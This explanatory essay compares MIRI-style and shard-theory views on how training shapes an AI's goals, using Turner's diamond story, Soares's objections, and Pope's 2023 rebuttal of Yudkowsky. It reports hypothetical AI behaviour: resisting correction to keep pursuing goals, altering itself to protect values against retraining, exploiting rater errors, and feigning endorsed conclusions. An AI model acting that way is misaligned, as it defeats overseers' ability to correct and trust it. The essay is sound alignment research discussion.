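# Do MIRI-style and shard-theory researchers differ on empirical predictions or only on framing?

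## What do the two camps claim about how an AI comes to have goals?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Programmers train a modern system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well. This training produces whatever goals the system has; programmers don't write them in by hand. Since 2022, two groups of alignment researchers have argued about what kind of goals training produces.

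The older group formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's best-known writers are its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. "MIRI-style researchers" are these two and others who share their view that a capable AI will probably pursue goals its makers did not intend. The younger group proposed shard theory, which holds that learned values are many separate influences on decisions, each active in some contexts and shaped by past rewards. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, mainly developed the theory.

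The two positions appeared within weeks of each other. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, came out in June. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) began *Shard Theory*, a sequence of twelve posts, on 14 July. Soares published a reply that October, and the *Shard Theory* page on LessWrong, the web forum where most of the argument took place, lists posts for and against from every year since.

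### What both sides deny

Suppose a designer trains a simulated robot to reach a goal square in a room. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, which here means choosing a move based on a picture of the room. Reward is the number that the training process uses to adjust the policy after the robot acts, here 1 for reaching the square and 0 otherwise. In every training room, the goal square happens to be the only red object. The designer then puts the robot in a new room with a blue goal square and a red chair. The robot's generalisation is how it behaves in a situation like this, which differs from those in its training.

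We can't tell from the training record which way the robot will go. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) uses the red-object case to argue that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, because the two always occur together in training.

Neither camp expects a system to adopt its training target as its own goal merely because training pushed towards that target. In item 16 of his list, Yudkowsky discusses the loss function, the error score that training lowers, much as it raises reward. He writes that training hard on an exact loss function does not thereby "create an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the system goes on pursuing in new environments. His evidence is human evolution, in which natural selection optimised our ancestors only for spreading their genes, yet humans do not explicitly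 pursue that. Turner draws the same inference from evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce fitness optimisers. He concludes that "we select for X" cannot by itself establish "we get an agent which optimises X".

Yudkowsky and Turner still disagree about reward. In item 19 of his list, Yudkowsky grants that, on paper, current methods can align a system on direct functions of its sense data and reward, but not on anything further out in the world. Turner has replied that researchers know no better how to make a network care about its reward than about anything else. Yudkowsky thus treats reward as the closest thing to a target that training might install, while Turner denies that it is a target at all. Later experiments on reward-seeking bear directly on Turner's claim.

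### Rewards that strengthen habits

The arithmetic of reinforcement learning explains why Turner thinks so. In the simplest methods of the kind his essay addresses, a robot that takes action *a* in situation *s* and then receives reward *R* has its network's parameters θ changed by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that situation. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small step size. Reward multiplies the size of the change, but the policy does not need to observe or represent *R*. The robot acquires a stronger tendency to act that way in situations its network treats as similar. Turner describes this by saying that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

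His first version made the stronger claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew that as a general claim about these methods but kept the narrower one about kinds of action in kinds of situation. Shard theory still needs something like the stronger version. According to LessWrong's summary, when a shard's activity leads to reward, the circuits that implement the shard become more likely to fire again on similar inputs.

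Pope and Turner explain the rest with the example of a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby has only a reflex to grab juice in front of it and drink. Later, when it has a rough model of the room, it happens to turn round, finds juice, and drinks. The reward strengthens the tendency to turn round when juice is behind it. Reward also strengthens small computations that predict which movement will bring juice into view, and these develop into a crude ability to plan. By then the baby has many other shards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a friend's smile, which triggers reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend.

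A baby that keeps turning between the juice and a friendly adult gets neither, so learning tends to remove such dithering. The planner has to settle on one course of action while several shards influence it. In what Pope and Turner call bidding, the juice shard raises the chance of plans that lead to juice, according to the baby's model of the world, and other shards raise or lower the chance of the same plans. They guessed that most shards optimise only about as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does, although according to LessWrong, some shards in large networks could become sophisticated enough for a researcher to model them as negotiating.

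On this view, the robot in the new room has an influence towards red objects that is active when red is in view, and perhaps others, such as a habit of heading for the side of the room where the square usually lay. Which influence prevails depends on the situation and the history of rewards. Shard theory's practical advice is therefore to choose rewards that build the right influences instead of looking for a target that would be safe to maximise. The view also explains shard theorists' interest in how people form values. Daniel Filan, interviewing Pope for AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI alignment research, opened with the assumption that the way to study values is to study how humans develop their desires.

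### Capability that outruns the goal

Yudkowsky also starts from the gap between training target and learned goal, but he draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. Many inner goals fit any given training record, and he expects the first ones training reaches to be wrong. Designers cannot easily tell, because a loss function scores outward behaviour, and he says in item 17 that there is no general method for putting a particular inner property into a system or verifying that it is there.

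Yudkowsky next argues that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to false predictions, which raise the loss. But a goal that matches the loss function on every training case and departs from it elsewhere produces no error for training to correct. He adds in item 21 that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer, whereas an agent's utility function, the scale on which it scores outcomes, could be anything. In item 22, he proposes that general intelligence has a "relatively simple core structure", which training finds because it solves so many problems at once. He sees no such core for wanting what the designers want, and concludes that once a system's abilities begin to carry over to very unfamiliar situations, they will carry over further than its alignment does.

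The endpoint is an agent that pursues its accidental goals consistently. The ideal case is an expected utility maximiser, which scores possible outcomes on one consistent scale and picks the action with the highest expected score. The agent gets there partly through reflection, in which it examines and revises its own conflicting values. Yudkowsky holds that reflection has several possible stopping points and that nothing steers it to the one humans would choose. Such an agent also has reason to resist correction, since it can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. In the words of item 23, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". The simulated robot's preference for red had little consequence, but the same sort of mistake in a system that could outplan its makers would determine what happens to everything else.

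A shard theorist can largely accept the early steps of this argument. The dispute is over the later steps, which Yudkowsky supports with an abstract argument and what he calls "our one data point", human evolution. Pope and Turner think learning within a human lifetime is the better comparison. On item 21, Turner denied that alignment has any separate tendency not to generalise. He argued that if an AI cares about bananas halfway through training, that concern will lead it to steer its further training so that it keeps caring about them. Even here, he was not certain that he and Yudkowsky disagreed, and wrote that "maybe I just use words differently than Eliezer".

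### Wentworth's position

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has ties to both groups. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an early overview, came out of Wentworth's stream of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. But Udell writes in *Team Shard Status Report* (2022) that Team Shard belonged to that stream only "on paper" and was in reality spread across the Berkeley alignment community.

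In AXRP's episode 15 (2022), Wentworth described his research programme as an attempt to understand agency, in bacteria and financial markets as well as machines, through natural abstractions. The hypothesis is that the world itself favours certain concepts, so very different learners will end up with roughly the same ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says this one belief explains most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. If the hypothesis is false, a powerful AI will have no concepts that faithfully match "human" or "instruction", and Wentworth would then find a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that the hypothesis is false at about 10 to 20%.

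Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects an AI to share concepts such as "electron", but expects much less overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, including human values. He guessed that the larger disagreement was over whether machine learning can point an AI in any direction its builder chooses. Wentworth answered that he does not expect training to do that either, which is why he is "nowhere near as optimistic as Quintin". He places his hopes in other methods, such as finding the search process inside a trained network and redirecting it. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about what training achieves but not about what the trained system can understand, so sorting people into camps by their overall optimism would misplace him.

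### Prediction or framing

Two views differ empirically if some describable observation is more probable on one than on the other. Otherwise, they differ only in framing. The larger the ratio between the two probabilities, the stronger the evidence the observation would provide. The red chair example fails this test because both camps think a robot might well run to the chair. The observation need not be one we can make today. Yudkowsky writes in item 13 of his list that many alignment problems will not appear until systems are dangerous. Predictions about such problems still count, though they are hard to check, which is convenient for those who hold them.

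Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has argued that shard theory offers nothing to test. He wrote that it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", but a new description of what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He regretted this because he thought the idea could have addressed the better question of how simple heuristics combine into parts that pursue goals, and how those parts combine into a rational agent. Another participant in the discussion objected that shard theory begins with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that hold beliefs and negotiate, but explains little about how the rules develop into the shards.

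Turner conceded much of this. He agreed that there was a substantial gap and said he had "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material. He said he had written about the emergence of rational agents once in some detail, and had discussed a less closely related matter, possible convergence to a utility function, in places such as his proposal for training an AI that values diamonds. After that he had turned to experiments. He did not concede the main criticism. As he reads it, the usual assumption is an "ensemble of shallow statistical functions", whereas shard theory predicts that intelligence is gradually built out of interlocking heuristics. Someone could look for that difference inside a network. But it separates shard theory from the sceptics of deep learning, whom Ngo had used as his comparison, and leaves open whether it separates shard theory from MIRI. Shard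 theory still has no formal version, and MATS's *Team Shard* page, which advertises the research stream that Turner now mentors with Alex Cloud of Anthropic, invites applicants to help formalise it.

Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist and co-founder of the Sentience Institute, had offered a gentler assessment in November 2022. He divided shard theory into a hunch, a question, a theory and an insight. The hunch is that human values are a good place to look for evidence about alignment. The question is how the brain comes to act on its values and how designers could use the answer. The theory, still being developed, addresses the first part of that question and is about humans. The insight is whatever carries over to AI. Anthis thought that Pope and Turner were mostly building a language in which someone could later state falsifiable claims, and that "value" could replace "shard" in their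 main post with little loss. The division matters because one part can be wrong while another is right. Turner pointed out, for instance, that his argument about reward does not depend on a network containing shards.

Turner replied to Anthis that calling shard theory a theory "may have been a mistake" and that precise predictions were still to come, but he did offer an informal one. Suppose an agent is trained on mazes whose exit is red and always in the right half. Shard theory suggests that the agent will not run a single search for the exit in every context. It may instead have one component that favours going right and another that favours red things, and pursue either competently depending on what is in view. This prediction contradicts the view that one goal is active everywhere. However, a MIRI-style researcher need not hold that view about a maze-solver, because Yudkowsky's claims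 about a general core and consistent goals concern far more capable systems. A prediction that divides the two camps would have to be about an agent that can plan well and revise its own values.

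## Would an AI trained to value diamonds still value them after reflecting on itself?

Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) follows an imagined AI of this more capable kind from its first training data to the point where it rewrites itself. Turner chose diamonds as the goal because they are far simpler than human values but still test whether training can make an AI value something in the world. The story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, so long as it makes a great many diamonds. Turner invented the details and thought many would turn out wrong, but he expected the outline to work given some sensible design choices.

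### From approaching diamonds to a values handshake

A large network first learns to predict text, images and other data, and acquires a concept of diamond along the way. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them.

Next, the designers reward the robot for approaching diamonds. As with the red goal square, the robot might learn to approach something else, such as anything shiny, so they swap in a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object and penalise the robot for approaching those. Turner expects training to settle on a simple rule (if a diamond is nearby, approach it) because the network already represents diamonds and few of its other concepts separate the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones. He also argues that the robot can't behave well merely to protect some other goal from correction this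 early, because it doesn't yet know that it is in training.

The tasks then get harder. The robot plays chess and solves mazes, and finds a diamond and a reward at the end of each. The rewards strengthen its maze-solving or chess-playing, depending on the task, but every reward also strengthens the diamond shard, which comes to influence most decisions. The designers also penalise the robot for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training favours the parts of the robot that pursue more diamonds over the parts that settle for enough. The robot also develops a shard for seeking power, which helps in many tasks, and weaker ones for human approval and for reward itself.

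In Turner's account, the AI starts to reflect on itself because it keeps learning to predict what it will observe, which requires predicting its own choices. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when they are near. If she imagines walking past a bag and forgets that the sight will tempt her, she predicts her own behaviour wrongly. The AI similarly learns which shards drive which decisions, and how further training will change them. If it mainly values diamonds, it then protects that value by testing changes on a copy of itself and restoring an earlier version if a change weakens its interest in diamonds.

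Its shards still conflict. A shard that favors seeing diamonds may send the AI to look at a nearby one while a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere expires. If the AI had acquired the 100 first, it could have looked at the nearby diamond afterwards, and both shards would have done better. In what Turner calls a values handshake, the shards active at the time avoid such losses by agreeing on a single utility function, which the AI then applies everywhere. He expects the shards that pursue diamonds most aggressively to dominate the agreement, because the gambles strengthened them.

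All this depends on early learning having a lasting effect. One commenter doubted that it would in very large networks, where each update changes little and training may strengthen every rule that fits the data instead of building on the one that succeeded first. The commenter conceded that larger training sets might offset this, but thought it too good to be true that the quirks of training would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that sounding too good to be true doesn't make something fail. Experiments on ordinary networks could help settle whether the effects of early learning last, without waiting for an AI that reflects on itself.

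### Soares's objections and Turner's answers

In a reply on 13 October 2022, Soares first questioned whether the training would produce a general intelligence. He argued that a robot rewarded for reaching diamonds never has to think much, and that if the designers add tasks that demand thought, the rewards for those tasks will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his chess games and mazes already demanded thought. He also explained how the robot might surpass the people it had imitated. Simple statistical formulas often beat human experts, who notice the right features but weigh them badly, and reinforcement could similarly reweigh the robot's copied skills. He was not worried about the extra goals because he only needed diamonds to be prominent among the AI's values.

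Soares also expected the robot to value things correlated with diamonds, such as glittering objects, stones cut in stylised ways, or being near a diamond rather than the diamond existing. Turner asked why it would value these instead of diamonds, rather than as well as diamonds. He called such proxies one of his main worries, but a surmountable one. He thought they would form long before the AI was dangerous, so researchers could look for them inside ordinary networks.

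Soares's remaining objection was that what shards turn into on reflection depends heavily on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. For example, many people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another but could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care about people they can't see, or decide that seeing them should never have mattered so much. Ngo, posting as ricraz in *ricraz's Shortform*, gives an example of the first outcome, in which ordinary concern for others' welfare grows into strict utilitarianism. Soares added that we can't predict from a value's strength whether it will survive. Someone may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may outlast the enjoyment.

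Turner agreed that reflection was sensitive in some ways and said the subject needed a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. But he thought there was a strong argument that the AI would still value diamonds. If the AI chooses mainly by how many diamonds will result, it will reject a utility function that would lead it to make none, because it predicts fewer diamonds. In his view, the pleasure of mocking a rival group is vulnerable because it directly opposes other strong values that take part in reflection, such as kindness. Diamond-making only competes with other aims for energy and materials, which leaves room for trade, since one kind of comet might suit diamonds and another might suit staples.

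### Two different diamond problems

Some of this disagreement arises because Soares and Turner judged the story against different tasks. MIRI had posed the problem of building an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, even with unlimited computing power. It hoped a solution would teach researchers how to aim minds in general. Soares faulted Turner for not arguing that reflection would end at "maximize diamond" in particular, but Turner had never set out to argue that. He thought MIRI had chosen the wrong practice problem, and in December 2022 he added a note to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* saying that an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity like diamonds seems "extremely hard and anti-natural".

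Soares wrote that an AI that made a decent amount of diamond while spending much of its resources on other things would represent more progress than one that made a little. But he predicted that even an AI that had somehow acquired a diamond shard would probably fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why the shard wouldn't oppose that plan. Soares and Turner expect different outcomes from the same starting point, an AI that has a strong diamond shard when it begins to reflect.

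Human evolution is the nearest natural case, and commenters on Soares's reply disagreed about it. Evolution gave people correlates of reproduction, such as a desire to have sex and to keep their children safe. One commenter pointed out that people have not stopped having children as they have grown more powerful. Another answered that richer and better-educated people have fewer, and that fertility below replacement eventually leaves no descendants. The first replied that some people still want large families, so the problems Soares described were real but did not guarantee complete failure. That seems fair, but people cannot yet rewrite their own minds, so we can learn little from this case about the step on which Soares and Turner differ most.

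### How the planning context could decide

An example with invented numbers makes that step easier to examine. Let a shard's weight be its share of the influence over a decision. The diamond shard has weight 0.9 near diamonds and 0.1 in abstract planning, and the AI makes 80% of its decisions near diamonds and the rest while planning. If reflection averages over all the AI's decisions, the diamond shard's weight in the final utility function is

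0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the planning context decides alone, the weight is 0.10.

Suppose the AI considers a change to itself that would give the diamond shard one unit less of what it favours and the other shards 0.2 units more. With the averaged weights, the change scores −0.74 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about −0.69, and the AI rejects it. With the planning weights, it scores −0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2 = +0.08, and the AI accepts. Turner's argument therefore holds with the averaged weights but not with the planning weights, although the AI behaves identically near diamonds in both cases. He did state that the argument requires the AI to decide mainly by diamonds "in the relevant context". But an AI weighs changes to itself while planning, so a record of walking up to diamonds is poor evidence that it meets this condition.

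A commenter on Soares's reply gave a reason to expect the planning context to determine the AI's final values. The commenter expected the final utility function to mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thought, such as an interest in science or power. The commenter compared the other shards to an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which the planning part of the mind treats as a quirk to work around. If this is right, the diamond shard's final weight is closer to 0.10 than to 0.74, and may be below 0.10.

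Turner would not accept a planning weight of 0.1. In his story, the shard for acquiring diamonds is active in most situations and can shape plans of any kind. If its planning weight is also 0.9, both procedures give 0.90, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Another commenter suggested raising the planning weight by treating reflection as a context like any other and rewarding the AI when it reflects and concludes in favour of diamonds. But an AI could earn this reward by reporting the right conclusion without holding it. A participant who proposed training a million variants and studying the best raised a similar worry, that the seemingly better agents might "just be better liars".

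The numbers support Soares's claim that the result is sensitive to the procedure, since the same shards give 0.74 or 0.10, but they don't establish his prediction of a universe without diamonds. If the shards divide resources in proportion to their weights, then even at 0.10 the AI devotes a tenth of everything it controls to diamonds. Turner would count that as a success, but by MIRI's standard it would be a failure. If the strongest coalition takes everything, there may be no diamonds at all. Turner's best guess was that a shard's share is roughly linear in its strength once the AI endorses the shard to some degree on reflection. Neither he nor Soares offered evidence for a particular rule.

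### Wentworth on faulty labels

Wentworth thought the problem would arise earlier, during training. Commenting on Turner's post, he called most of the pieces "basically right" but thought it was a fatal mistake to assume that people would reward the robot correctly every time. If their errors follow any simple pattern, he argued, training will favour a shard that exploits the pattern, because it matches the rewards better than the diamond shard does. He gave the example of an AI that had learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that it looked to human judges as if it had grasped the ball.

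Pope doubted that a network would readily work out the process behind its rewards. He noted that even neuroscientists do not usually pursue the activation of their own reward circuitry. He expected the AI to form many shards with slightly different ideas of a diamond, so it might prefer polished stones to rough slabs. Turner conceded that he shouldn't have written "perfectly", but denied that his story needed perfect labels. He asked what would go wrong if a trainer rewarded 99% of approaches to cut gems and 90% of approaches to uncut ones.

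Wentworth replied that missing rewards do little harm, but that rewarding the AI for approaching a convincing fake is dangerous. He argued that such a reward strengthens a shard for things that look like diamonds without strengthening the diamond shard, so the look-alike shard prevails when the two later conflict. Turner thought the AI would value both diamonds and look-alikes, because many other rewards, such as those for collecting diamonds in a video game, would mainly strengthen the diamond shard.

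A researcher could test this by rewarding an agent for a known share of fakes and later making it choose between a fake and a real diamond. Wentworth expected the better-matching shard to gain weight exponentially, while Turner expected the damage to grow roughly in proportion to the share of errors. Wentworth later said his argument did not depend on exponential growth, and that long training on varied data or winner-take-all competition between shards might be enough.

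He also noticed that nothing in the training rewards the AI for making diamonds. It might only want to be near them, or even dislike diamonds that are far away, so he suggested rewarding it for increasing the amount of diamond that exists. Turner agreed that designers could add this reward, but thought the AI would probably start making diamonds without it. He gave the example that he would like to build Dyson swarms, vast arrays of solar collectors around a star, even though nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

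A larger question is how good the rewards have to be. If an AI searches for the plan that scores highest on some objective, its designers need robust grading, which means an objective that gives no high score to any bad plan the AI could imagine. Turner considers robust grading hopeless and thinks his story avoids the need for it. In the story, the designers need to give good rewards only in situations the robot actually meets, and only until it can steer its own training. He imagines an AI whose diamond concept wrongly activates for certain diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria. An AI searching for the highest score would grow the bacteria, but Turner's AI would predict that growing them yields no diamonds and would not pursue the plan.

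Another commenter asked how looking for such a loophole differs from thinking longer about more plans, since a search through every plan would find the loophole either way. Turner was confident that they differ, but had no general rule for which high-scoring plans an agent will decline to examine. Wentworth thought Turner had discarded sound arguments along with the old framing. The argument "reward a proxy and get an agent that cares about the proxy" can be restated in terms of shards, and Turner accepted that giving rewards during training might take considerable skill. They still disagreed about how much an imperfect result would matter. Turner preferred a guaranteed 10% of the reachable universe to a 20% chance of all of it, and he thought more shards made it more likely that some would favour what people want. Wentworth cited Yudkowsky's argument that removing a single human value, boredom,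 is enough to produce a dystopia.

### Turner's concession about expected utility maximisers

In a separate discussion, someone asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximiser. He agreed that "a wide range of shard-based mind-structures" would, though he called this a mild statement. His example was an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. If daydreaming about dogs disrupts its work, it ends up with fewer of both, so both shards push it towards a more consistent way of deciding. But the shards determine which utility function it adopts, so it would reject one that it could foresee filling the universe with dog-like and diamond-like squiggles.

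The concession removes one apparent difference between the camps. The handshake ends in a single utility function, so an agent that is consistent after reflection would not count against shard theory. A jumble of influences in an early system would not count against Soares either, because he expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" that sorts itself out over time.

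They still disagree about what the final utility function will favour. Turner expects it to look acceptable by the standards of the AI's earlier values. The questioner replied that shards might choose badly, that a function acceptable to the AI's shards might be terrible for people, and that competition might push AIs into becoming optimisers before they were ready. The first objection applies directly to the diamond case, because the shards can reject only the consequences they foresee.

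In the discussion of his later essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner accepted that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks. But he rejected the claim that those AIs will have the specific internal structure for pursuing goals that classic alignment theory assumes. The participant he was answering held that something like a goal-directed optimiser is still the best guess for a mature intelligence, because no other known motivational structure looks close to stable under reflection.

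## Did Pope and Yudkowsky make different predictions in 2023?

In early 2023, Yudkowsky argued on the Bankless podcast that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, published that March, answers the interview claim by claim. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He argued that Yudkowsky had given poor reasons for thinking current methods can't align AI, but he did not offer a new method himself.

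In some of his objections, Pope forecasts what AI systems will do. In others he says that Yudkowsky compares AI with the wrong thing, such as evolution, computer security or rocket building. A disagreement about comparisons is empirical only if a different comparison leads to a different forecast, and Pope doesn't always give one.

### Forecasts about current methods

ChatGPT was made by training a network to predict text and then applying a little reinforcement learning. As Pope understood him, Yudkowsky thought this method too unreliable to contribute much to the economy, but expected that with so much money going into AI, someone would stumble on a better one, which would end the world soon afterwards. Pope expected the current method to keep working. He listed eleven more exotic approaches, including networks that edit their own weights, and said that most don't work very well and that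 those that do are usually compatible with existing alignment methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people prefer. He expected future advances to follow the same pattern and create only "ordinary engineering challenges" for alignment.

These forecasts conflict, and Pope's has held up better on the training recipe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, describes laboratories that have greatly expanded the reinforcement-learning part of the recipe and kept the rest. The study's results on alignment are more mixed.

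Yudkowsky also made what he called a "very unreliable wild guess" about inner goals. He suggested that a system trained hard to predict humans might come to like tiny things that meet the definition of a human but are much easier to predict. Pope answered that these models predict text but don't have prediction as a goal. He wrote that when a prompt tells a model it can influence its future training data, the model picks texts that suit the role in the prompt, not simply the most predictable ones. This is evidence against a plain desire for easy prediction in the models of 2023. But Yudkowsky also denies that training a system toward a target makes that target its goal, so the observation doesn't count against most of his view.

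### Evolution as two training runs

On the podcast, Yudkowsky repeated his argument that training will miss its target, as evolution did when it produced people who don't pursue genetic fitness. His example was ice cream. Our ancestors wanted honey, strawberries and cooked gazelle. Ice cream combines sugar, salt and fat in a way that nothing in their environment did, and it suits our taste buds better than the foods they evolved to want.

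Pope replied by dividing any learning system into three levels. The top level is the largely fixed instructions for learning, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI. The middle level is what the learner has learned, stored in the connections between neurons or in the network's weights. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this knowledge to the current situation. Natural selection works on the top level, and genes don't carry the values that parents learned, so each child has to learn values afresh. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, works directly on the middle level.

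Pope sees ancestral and modern humans as the products of two training runs. Ancestral humans grew up being rewarded for eating gazelle and modern humans for eating ice cream, so it is unsurprising that they like different foods. The usual worry about AI concerns a single system that learns in one environment and then acts in another. Pope predicts that two systems with different training will diverge more than one system does when its surroundings change, so he thinks the evolutionary comparison makes people too pessimistic.

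In Pope's version of the ice cream story, the genome builds circuits that produce reward when someone eats sugar, fat or salt. A person tries ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Food companies then make money by selling whatever triggers the circuits most. No learned value misfires at any step. Pope's lesson for alignment was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admitted that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

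Pope added that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have favoured circuits that tied their values to that concept. He compared shaping values through evolution to landing a plane at a particular airport by choosing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off. An AI, by contrast, will presumably have a concept of human values during training.

### What a MIRI-style researcher can answer

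Pope is right that natural selection and gradient descent act on different things, but Yudkowsky's conclusion can still hold. Precise control over the weights doesn't tell designers which values they have produced, because, as Yudkowsky points out in his list, the loss scores only outward behaviour. His argument then rests on the limits of the training record, and the human case only illustrates it. Pope has said in another comment that an optimiser controls a system better when it has access to the system's internals, even if the person using the optimiser has no idea how the system works. That supports better control over behaviour in training, but it doesn't settle which values produce the behaviour.

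The ice cream example can also apply within a single lifetime. Many people like their first spoonful because their taste circuits already respond to sugar and fat. An AI's learned values could play the same role. Suppose a network has learned to favour features that went along with high ratings. Once it can make things that never appeared in training, it may prefer whichever has the most of those features, without any new reward. Pope could answer that nobody craves ice cream before tasting it, and that learned values need not be as crude as taste. An experimenter could test for this preference by offering a trained system an unfamiliar option that exaggerates a rewarded feature, and recording its choice before any further training.

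Pope's argument is also weaker for an AI that keeps learning after its release. It would go through something like a second training run, with rewards its designers had not planned, much as a modern child grows up among foods that no ancestor ate. His advice about rewards would still apply, but the designers would have to follow it in settings they don't control.

Having the right concept also doesn't guarantee having the right value. Many people today understand genetic fitness but don't adopt it as their goal. Pope can fairly reply that nothing rewarded them for adopting it. The dispute is then about whether trainers can reward an AI for serving human values rather than for pleasing its raters. Wentworth raised the same worry about faulty labels in the diamond story.

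### Mind space and the strawberry

On the podcast, Yudkowsky pictured the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope called this "extremely misleading". Real data with many dimensions, he wrote, almost always cluster on thin surfaces called manifolds, which vary in far fewer directions than the space around them. He cited researchers who trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. In such a method, every network that training can reach has the form

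θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting set of parameters, z is the list of 40 numbers, and P is a fixed matrix that turns them into changes to all 30 million parameters. Ordinary training is less restricted, but Pope expected it too to produce a narrow range of minds. He expected that range to lie close to humans, because brains and leading AI systems both combine a great deal of prediction with a little reinforcement, and because the AIs learn mostly from human text.

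A commenter, probably the LessWrong user Vaniver, considered this Pope's strongest point but did not think it obviously contradicted Yudkowsky. The commenter told Yudkowsky that he would probably be disappointed, because Pope had called his description misleading without seeming to check whether a related argument works on Pope's own picture. The two pictures are compatible, since Yudkowsky was describing all the minds that could exist and Pope was describing the ones people are likely to build soon. A narrow range of designs can also contain very different goals, because changing one of the 40 numbers might reverse what a system pursues. Pope's forecast that near-future AIs will have values similar to people's is testable, but it doesn't follow from the number of dimensions alone.

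In the strawberry task, which resembles MIRI's diamond problem, an AI must make a copy of a strawberry that is identical down to the cells. Yudkowsky said it would be hard to get an AI to do this without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope partly rejected the test, as Turner did with the diamond problem. He objected that nobody could raise a child to value only copying a strawberry, so the task requires a way of forming values unlike the one that produced ours. He would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing science and avoiding disruption, and then direct it to copy the strawberry.

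Pope predicted that helpfulness would be far easier to teach an AI than strawberry duplication. He wrote that in deep learning, progress on instilling a tendency roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it. Human text has countless examples of people helping one another and almost none of anyone duplicating strawberries.

### Smooth gains and a misread remark

Yudkowsky expected sudden progress and cited the board game Go, in which programs went from competing with professionals to beating the world champion within about a year. A year or so later, AlphaGo Zero mastered the game without studying human play. Pope replied that abilities at single tasks often jump, while average performance over many tasks rises much more smoothly. He suggested that a laboratory could probably train a network in about a second to sort lists better than any human, and that nobody should draw conclusions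 about general intelligence from that. Go also has an exact score, which lets a program practise without limit, but scientific research has no such score.

Pope therefore expected AI to improve smoothly, though not necessarily slowly, and to stay worse than people at some tasks while surpassing them at others. A single new model that suddenly beat people at everything would be strong evidence against his view. Smooth progress is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he predicted a sudden jump without saying when or at what level of ability it would happen.

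Their one direct exchange was about self-improvement. Yudkowsky called Pope's essay "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope chose his reply to Yudkowsky's remark that current AI doesn't get smarter as it runs, though he said he most wanted an answer on evolution. In that reply, Pope had pointed out that models do get smarter during training, and even get better at learning. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him, because he had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs the finished model.

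Pope said this reading had never occurred to him, since he saw a human lifetime of learning and one run of a trained network as completely different things. He added the correction to his essay and argued that the corrected claim was wrong too. He wrote that developers choose to separate acting from learning and could have made AlphaGo Zero update itself during games. Other researchers had built systems that learn continuously, without huge gains in efficiency. With the misunderstanding corrected, the two still differed on the effects of learning on the job. Yudkowsky implied that it could make progress much more sudden, while Pope expected steady improvement from it.

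Yudkowsky did not address the evolution argument in that exchange. He complained that Pope had responded to an unscripted podcast for a lay audience, and suggested that Pope pick an item from the *AGI Ruin* list. Pope pointed out that he had published a post on item 16 seven months earlier, and that it had drawn less than 5% as many comments as the new essay got in a day.

Others did reply when Pope returned to the subject in April, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. A sharp left turn is a sudden leap in an AI's capabilities that its alignment does not survive. Pope argued that humanity's leap had causes specific to evolution. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Pope's argument as the claim that culture fully explains the leap, because it let people keep part of what earlier generations had learned.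 Mowshowitz objected that explaining one episode doesn't make it useless as evidence about others. One critic thought AIs that help with AI research, or find their own training data, would be doing what human culture did. Another doubted the biology, because many animals already pass information to their young outside their genes, for instance by teaching them, so it is unlikely that a large gain from doing so had gone unused.

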